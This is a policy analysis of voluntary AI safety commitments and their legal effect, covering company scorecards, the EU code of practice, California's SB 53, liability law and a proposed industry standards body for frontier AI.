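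Anthropic explained the last change at length. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, because staff have a reason to avoid a finding that they know would force a pause. This argument has some merit, but a promise to pause is most useful when the company would rather not pause, and people who relied on this one have lost it even if Anthropic's reasons were good. The explanation at least lets outsiders judge the change, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind made their edits silently.

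This sample is too small to show how common loosening is, and a change in wording may not reflect a change in practice. But other reports also suggest that companies are loosening their commitments. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) describes an outside review which found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

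### The 2023 White House commitments

The best attempt to check conduct against a specific set of promises concerns the commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration by July 2024. The eight commitments were to:

- test models internally and externally for dangers before release
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
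- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what models can do and where they fail
- research risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

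The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple met four (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the average does not show that companies kept half their promises. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they may have acted on the others without announcing it, sometimes for good reason.

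Security for model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglects security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators, and each indicator was met by at least one company, so other companies could probably disclose more without much danger.

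The highest average, 92% for identifying AI-generated content, overstates how well the companies did. Eight of the 16 made no audio or image models and got credit because the commitment didn't apply to them. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. When a commitment was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

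The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. This is weak evidence that the Forum improves conduct, because all six had signed in the first round and the Forum admits only firms that already publish safety guidelines. In addition, one of the 30 indicators was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and the companies that met it were largely Forum members.

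Wang and colleagues also could not establish whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. A company that had always tested its models before release would get the same point as one that started testing because of its promise. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, describing what they did for each commitment and especially what they would not have done otherwise. Such reports would take little effort and would have made the 2023 commitments much easier to assess.

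### What companies disclose after release

The Partnership on AI has checked whether companies follow part of its guidance. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what 13 providers publish about the effects of their models once people are using them. The providers are Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the transparency report divides four practices into 19 processes and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

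Pratt and Tanjaya wrote both the new report and its 2025 baseline, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. The ratings describe progress between the two.

| Practice | Situation in 2025 | Progress by leading companies | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Little sharing, with Anthropic an early exception | Significant | Limited or moderate |
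| Support and share research on effects on society | Civil society and academics led the work on labour and the environment | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Companies watched for abuse but rarely published summaries | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Many feedback forms, few published summaries | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership's summary rates the rest of the field both "limited" and "moderate" on usage information, so that rating is uncertain. The ratings also measure progress rather than current performance. A company that published nothing in 2025 and a little in 2026 has made progress but may still be far behind.

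The clearest change is in the information available about usage. In 2025 Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies generally did not share even aggregated information about the effects of their models. A year later, the public had more information than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs. Much less information is available about harm. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside them knows how common other misuse is or how often serious incidents occur.

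Companies tend to publish what makes them look useful, and the Partnership's results fit that pattern. Some companies deserve credit for warning that AI may threaten entry-level jobs, though investors can also take that warning as a sign that the product works. None of the companies has published research on the risk of abuse faced by the workers who label its data. Without such disclosure, outsiders cannot tell which companies follow the Partnership's guidance on paying those workers a living wage.

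*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found through interviews that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. Independent researchers can't fill the gaps, because only the developers have reliable information on subjects like the origin of training data and the work of content moderators.

The Partnership has some reason to be gentle with these companies, since several of them helped found it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a tougher academic measure, instead reports a decline, with the average score falling from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Part of the fall may come from new and harder questions. The two results are also compatible, because the index covers how companies build their models as well as what happens afterwards. A company can publish charts of how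 people use its chatbot while revealing less about its training data.

### Why disclosure is not enough

Most of these scores measure what companies write. Suppose one company publishes 40 pages about a filter that attackers defeat one time in five, while another publishes nothing about a filter that stops nearly every attack. The first company would rank higher on every scorecard built on public documents. To find out which filter works better, someone has to attack both, and that usually requires the developer's permission or an outside auditor with access.

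Even a tester with access would struggle to decide whether a company had kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. If testers' jailbreaks succeeded 3% of the time, the company could call its safeguards adequate, its critics could call them a failure, and the framework would contain no standard for deciding who was right. A company can also score well for having a threshold or hiring an auditor, even if the threshold is too high to catch anything or the auditor knows too little.

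Sometimes a company doesn't know how its own system has been used. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Anthropic came top and led five of the six areas, but the experts criticised its military work, including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. He added that even such a use would not have broken the company's rules, because a human made the final decision.

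### A test from the chemical industry

None of these studies compares, over time, companies that joined a scheme with similar companies that stayed out. Researchers have made that comparison in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow shared codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. The programme required no outside audits in its early years.

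*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

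The comparison group makes a big difference to the conclusion. In an invented example, an association's members cut their pollution from 100 units to 80, while non-members cut theirs from 60 to 42. The association could truthfully announce that its members had reduced pollution by 20%, but non-members cut theirs by 30%, perhaps because of new laws or better equipment available to everyone. Almost all the evidence on AI frameworks records what members did without showing what they would have done anyway.

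The incentives in the two industries are fairly similar. In both, a company can benefit from the reputation of a shared programme while leaving the expensive work to others, and the early rules had no real penalties. The finding is a reason for doubt when a coalition presents a long membership list as evidence of safety.

The result itself applies less well to AI. Frontier developers that join coalitions seem to disclose more than those that don't, whereas Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters. AI developers may also have more reason to prevent the worst accidents than chemical makers had to cut routine emissions, because a catastrophe could destroy the company responsible. But Union Carbide also had strong reason to prevent the Bhopal disaster and failed to, so this incentive isn't a reliable safeguard.

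The greatest difference is that nobody collects data on outcomes for AI like the data King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. A rough substitute would be to run the same secret set of attacks each year on models from companies that have signed a framework and from companies that haven't, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. This would measure how well the safeguards work rather than how well companies describe them, though with only a dozen or so frontier developers, the results would be much less certain than those for the chemical industry.

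## How voluntary frameworks gain legal effect

A company that breaks a voluntary framework usually faces nothing worse than criticism. But "voluntary" can mean that a company is free to stay out of a framework or that it is free to break the framework after joining, and the law can remove either freedom.

Data privacy programmes show how a voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. Between 2000 and 2020, Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, let US companies receive personal data from Europe if they promised to follow a list of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but if a company broke its promise or falsely claimed to belong, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case against it for deceiving consumers. The FTC brought dozens of these cases.

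The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance is voluntary both to adopt and to follow, at least for a company that never claims to follow it. California's SB 53 is almost the reverse of Privacy Shield, which companies could choose to join but whose principles they then had to follow. SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework but lets them decide most of what it contains.

### A code under a statute: the EU's code of practice

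The EU AI Act sets out the duties of model providers in a few paragraphs. The provider of a model that poses "systemic risk", which in practice means one of the most advanced on the market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which providers may choose to follow to show that they meet these duties. Under Recital 117, the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready in time, so even companies that disliked the idea of a code had a reason to help with it.

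Thirteen unpaid independent experts, appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, wrote the code. According to the Commission, more than 1,400 participants sent in over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops. The experts didn't need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, but companies could refuse to sign the code. It came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

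Critics thought the companies had too much influence on the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covered an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that model providers had their own workshops with the experts, while other workshop participants could do little more than upvote questions with emojis. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part. The Act does give providers a larger role than other groups, and they know the most about their models. That justifies some extra meetings, but it's a poor reason to restrict everyone else's participation so much. Euronews (2025) reported that the same groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

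The digital rights group CDT (2024) also objected to the code's content, arguing that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The third draft made measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material voluntary even for signatories, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the US government wrote to the Commission to object to the code, and that the Commission refused to delay enforcing the Act despite pressure from technology companies.

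The final text is a compromise. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they list a model's risks, but the only risks they must always assess in full are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text along with a statement in which the drafters call it "the best framework of its kind in the world".

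A signatory has to write a safety framework, follow it, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must contain measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, the safeguards each tier requires, and a forecast of when the company will reach the next tier. The signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The hypothetical developer from the section on frontier risk management would find these rules harder to satisfy. The code requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the tests. The developer's measured uplift was just under its threshold, but its study was too small to rule out a much larger effect. It could hardly claim to have left a margin when the threshold was in the middle of the range of likely results.

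The developer would also have to send the AI Office a report by the time it released the model, though the AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report. The full report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and all test results relevant to it. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, which prevents it from showing only the answers that make its model look safe.

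Several of the other rules fill gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. Under the code, a company normally can't delay publication by certain outside evaluators for more than 30 business days, and its model for dividing up responsibility must include internal audit. Companies must also log how and why they change their frameworks, so they can no longer change them without the AI Office knowing. The public may learn much less, because signatories have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

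Under the code, the company still sets its own risk tiers and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must now justify that decision to an authority that can demand more evidence.

Voluntary texts can also affect what the code requires. Many of its measures must be "appropriate", and one way to meet that test is to follow best practice, which the code defines as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best at assessing and reducing systemic risks. A Frontier Model Forum report on its members' shared practices is therefore possible evidence of what EU law requires. The members could also weaken the requirement if they all accept a weak method. The drafters partly guarded against this by requiring model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", a higher standard than best practice. A company that finds a better evaluation method can therefore raise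 the standard for the others, even if they would rather not follow.

### What a signature changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that the code creates legal uncertainties and includes measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

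The Commission says the code "does not impose obligations", which is right in the narrow sense that nobody can fine Meta for breaking a code it never signed. But Meta still has to comply with the Act. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), it should show this by reporting its measures to the AI Office and explaining why they are enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. So the AI Office may well use the code to judge Meta's compliance.

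Signatories get a simpler relationship with the regulator but no immunity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give companies more protection. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so the regulator would need evidence to show that the company has not met the duties the standard covers.

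| | Signs and follows the code | Doesn't sign | Follows a harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By keeping to the code | By other adequate means, such as a gap analysis | By meeting the standard |
| Legal presumption in its favour | No | No | Yes |
| What the AI Office looks at | Mainly whether it keeps to the code | Its own measures, probably with more requests for information | May take use of the standard into account |
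| Effect on a fine | The Commission may reduce it | No reduction under the code | No special rule in the guidelines |

The code is a stopgap until harmonised standards for these models exist, and writing them could take years. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by the think tank interface, calls the code "technically voluntary" but also "more or less a manual for compliance". The Commission could also give the code "general validity" throughout the EU through an implementing act, a type of binding decision. The AI Act doesn't specify what this would change for companies that hadn't signed.

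Companies are free to join the code, and the European Commission says they may withdraw at any time. While they are signatories, however, breaking the code draws the attention of a regulator with large powers. The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company has signed.

For the first year after the duties began on 2 August 2025, the AI Office promised not to fault signatories that were still putting the code into practice. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

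The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU has already reused the method for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which had more than 180 signatories by August 2026.

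### Laws that require a published framework

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

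The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. One is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Coalition texts enter California law through this phrase. The obvious candidates are ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Frontier Model Forum's reports, but the act doesn't define the phrase or name any of them. A developer could satisfy this clause by explaining that it had considered the Forum's advice and adopted only part of it.

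Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad press. A California act now requires covered companies to comply with their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

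Whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on how it worded its own framework. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber abilities. The group argued that OpenAI's framework, which the company had written and could rewrite, required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own over long periods, but admitted that the text was ambiguous.

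SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their safety promises, but it doesn't require those promises to be strict. Suppose one developer promises that jailbreaks will succeed less than 1% of the time, and testers jailbreak its model in 3% of attempts. Another promises only "appropriate" safeguards, and testers succeed in 10% of attempts. The first developer has probably broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the second's model is easier to misuse. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, though pressure from customers, staff and journalists, who can also read the frameworks, may limit the effect.

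The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the developer's own framework allowed the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version follows California's law much more closely. It requires large developers to publish a framework but drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

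Federal action could still override both laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress or a court overrides it. The threat of an override may still affect what other states are willing to pass.

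### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it follows a named framework. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A business that suffers a data breach can defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Following a framework is optional, but a business that does not follow one cannot use this defence.

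Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law prohibits a short list of practices, including developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review counts if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to its risk management framework) or another recognised framework. Adversarial testing and feedback from other people count even if the company follows no framework.

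The Texas rule protects a company that follows a NIST framework only if the company finds the violation itself, and only in cases that the state attorney general brings under this law. It doesn't help a company if an injured customer sues for negligence. Because the law mostly covers intentional wrongdoing, companies that would adopt a NIST framework were unlikely to need much protection from it.

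Colorado's 2024 AI act tied its legal defence more closely to the NIST framework than Texas's law does. The act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. To use the defence, a company had to discover and fix the violation and also comply with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. In Texas, following a framework is only one of several ways to qualify. But Colorado's act never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027. The new law dropped the duty of care, so companies no longer needed a defence against breaching it.

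A good safe harbour gives smaller companies a clear target and a reason to do work they might otherwise skip. But NIST didn't write its framework as a pass-or-fail test and doesn't certify anyone, so a court would have to decide what it means to "substantially" comply with advice that a company may adapt to its needs. ISO/IEC 42001 is better suited to a safe harbour because a company can show the court an auditor's certificate.

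### Contracts and government purchasing

A contract can make almost any voluntary text binding on the parties without legislation. A bank that buys a chatbot can require its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, report incidents or follow the Partnership on AI's guidance. If the supplier doesn't comply, the bank can cancel the contract or claim damages.

Governments can turn voluntary practices into requirements on a larger scale through their purchasing. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain certain information when they buy large language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. Model cards began as a voluntary practice among researchers. The rule was meant to keep what the administration considers political bias out of the models, not to prevent catastrophes, but companies that want federal customers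 must still produce the documents.

A government contract can make a voluntary framework binding. For example, NIST publishes security requirements for protecting sensitive information, which a business with no government work can ignore but which defence contracts make compulsory. In 2025 a research corporation affiliated with Georgia Tech paid $875,000, without a finding of liability, to settle claims that it had failed to meet such requirements and had given the Defense Department a false compliance score. An AI developer that promised an agency it would follow a safety framework, and then didn't, could face the same kind of claim.

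Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so someone harmed by a bank's AI model can't sue the supplier for breaking its promise to the bank. Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A national government can negotiate with OpenAI or Google, but a small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms.

### False promises and reasonable care

The general law on deception applies even where no statute mentions AI. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A developer that announced "outside experts test every model before release" and then skipped the tests would run a similar risk.

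The promise has to be specific, though. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code. The court held that such codes are "inherently aspirational", so publishing one is not a guarantee that everyone follows it. Courts would probably treat much of the language in AI frameworks the same way. It's also hard to show that a promise about biological weapons influenced a consumer's decision to buy a subscription for help with spreadsheets. SB 53 avoids this problem because its ban on false statements applies whether or not a consumer relied on them.

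Frameworks can also serve as evidence in negligence cases, where a court decides whether a company took reasonable care. If most developers test for a danger before release and one doesn't, the injured person can point to the common practice. A company that followed the framework can cite it in its defence. But an industry can't set the legal standard just by agreeing on it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court held the owners liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An AI company that met every baseline practice in a coalition's guidance could likewise be held liable for failing to take a cheap and obvious precaution that the guidance left out.

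A company's own rules can also be used against it in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They argue, among other things, that the company had loosened its published rules on how its models should handle conversations about suicide. Courts generally don't treat a company's internal policy as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires. But a jury may treat the policy as evidence of what the company knew.

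This gives developers a reason not to write detailed frameworks, because a developer with one gives future opponents more to quote than a developer with none. A safe harbour can offset this incentive by rewarding careful developers. A legal duty to publish a framework also reduces it, since every large developer then has one that opponents can quote.

### Do voluntary texts help lawmakers or hold them back?

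Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that they give legislators material that has already been tried. The history of frontier AI frameworks supports this quite well. Companies had been publishing them for about two years when the EU code and SB 53 adopted the idea. Legislators who had never run a model could see that companies were able to set and publish thresholds. The EU's experts wrote a code with detailed testing rules in less than a year, partly because they didn't have to invent the practice.

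The Partnership on AI took part in all four of the code's working groups and commented on several drafts. Its post *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, from the week the Commission approved the code, reports that the final version reflects "most of our recommendations". The post doesn't list the recommendations, so readers can't count how many were adopted, but they can gauge the coalition's influence by comparing what it praised and what it still wanted with the code itself.

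| What the Partnership favoured | What the code contains | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a wider range of risks, including to fundamental rights | Companies must consider these risks, but only four dangers always need full assessment | Partly |
| Outside evaluation of the most advanced models | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators | Mostly |
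| Legal protection for evaluators | Companies promise not to retaliate against certain evaluators who meet five conditions | Partly |
| Standard documentation | A common form for describing models | Yes |
| Monitoring and incident reporting after release | Both required | Yes |
| Detailed rules on what the public gets to see | Summaries only where necessary to deal with systemic risk | No |
| A threshold for systemic risk that matches those of other countries | Left to the Act and the Commission | No |

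The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of influence. The Act already required incident reporting and model evaluation, and many of the other 1,600 submissions must have asked for the same things. The Partnership would have a stronger case if it could point to a clause that changed after it objected. ACM Europe TPC, a computing society's technology policy committee, was more precise, reporting that 8 of its 12 recommendations on the first draft appeared in the second. That number can be checked, though it doesn't prove the committee caused the changes either.

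The Partnership wanted more public disclosure so that outsiders could judge the companies, but the code mostly sends the information to the regulator. The safety chapter also has nothing like the living wage for data workers in the Partnership's own guidance. That omission is understandable, because the experts could only fill in duties that the Act already contained. A coalition can promote a good idea, but lawmakers still have to write a law that provides for it.

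Opponents argue that voluntary texts limit what the law requires, or give governments an excuse to wait. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models instead of the binding rules the European Parliament wanted. The proposal failed, but the code of practice seems to have grown out of it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, build in a way to shut models down, and hire outside auditors. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires companies to write down and follow procedures that the leading companies already had. New York's amendments went in the same direction.

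The frameworks may not have caused this pattern. The companies lobbied against SB 1047, and both governors had reason to worry about driving an important industry away. Without voluntary frameworks, there might well have been no law at all instead of SB 53. The EU code is better evidence against the idea that voluntary frameworks set a ceiling on legal requirements, since it includes duties that no leading company had accepted in its own framework, such as limits on delaying an evaluator's findings. But the EU had already passed a binding act, with fines, before the experts started writing the code, whereas California's legislators had to find something that the governor would sign.

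Voluntary texts seem most useful to lawmakers who have already decided to regulate and need to know what is feasible. They do more harm when a government treats companies' existing practice as the most it can ask for. This problem will recur with the EU code, because the AI Office must review it at least every two years and companies have to sign each new version separately. If the Office proposes a stricter text, the companies that signed in 2025 can decline to sign it and explain their compliance another way, as Meta does now.

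## Industry self-regulation with auditors and sanctions

A company that ignores a coalition's guidance can usually stay in the coalition and keep selling its model. A self-regulatory organisation has more power because it sets rules for its members and punishes those that break them. To do this, it needs mandatory membership, rules clear enough that it can tell when a member has broken them, the right to inspect members, penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating, and a supervisor that can overrule it.

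### How FINRA binds brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal, the SEC "essentially farms out oversight to Finra".

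Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join. A firm that resigns because it dislikes the rules has to stop selling securities to the public.

FINRA drafts its own rules on matters such as advertising and staff supervision. The SEC publishes the drafts for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect, which can take up to 240 days. FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses to answer at all usually loses the right to work in the industry.

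FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel its members. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when the trading app Robinhood paid about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, over outages and misleading information.

The SEC inspects FINRA, can change its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court held that the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body use that much government power on its own.

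Compulsory membership matters most for AI, because fines alone may not deter a large developer. Suppose a safety rule would delay a launch by two months and cost the developer $400 million, and inspectors catch one violation in four. The fine would have to exceed

$400 million ÷ 0.25 = $1.6 billion

before breaking the rule became a losing bet. That is 28 times Robinhood's fine. Losing the right to sell the model would be a much better deterrent, but a club that companies can leave has no way to impose it.

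### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the US. Industry would fund the body, independent technical experts would sit on its board, and the federal government would oversee it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea.

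The companies had a practical reason to want a regulator with written standards. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of its models because of US export controls, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. With published standards, they would at least have known in advance what officials wanted.

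The administration was considering something similar. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. In early August, a White House meeting with the main developers produced another voluntary framework. The government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

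The federal plan then stalled. Stan attributes this to weak support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The explanations are compatible and come from the same anonymous sources, who spoke to the news site The Information. The sources also said the White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

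OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight.

### What the Standards Authority would do

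The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The name, tasks and timetable all come from anonymous sources. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no sign of a launch by early December.

According to 李, the authority would have four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
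- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying auditors and audit firms

These choices are sensible because developers report incidents in different ways, their promises are often too vague to check, and customers can't easily tell a good AI auditor from a bad one.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group also hadn't settled who would have to join. The authority would decide which models needed evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough.

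People under discussion for the top jobs included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-known people would help the authority's reputation but wouldn't give it power over a company that refused to cooperate.

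Stan notes that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The authority could write penalties into a membership contract, but a member facing a large penalty could leave. It could also refuse to certify a developer, but that would hurt the developer only if customers cared about the certificate.

A private body can sometimes rely on others to impose penalties. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A federal regulator also backs the institute and can shut a plant down. Insurers and large customers could put similar financial pressure on AI companies, but under the September plan no regulator would have comparable power over them.

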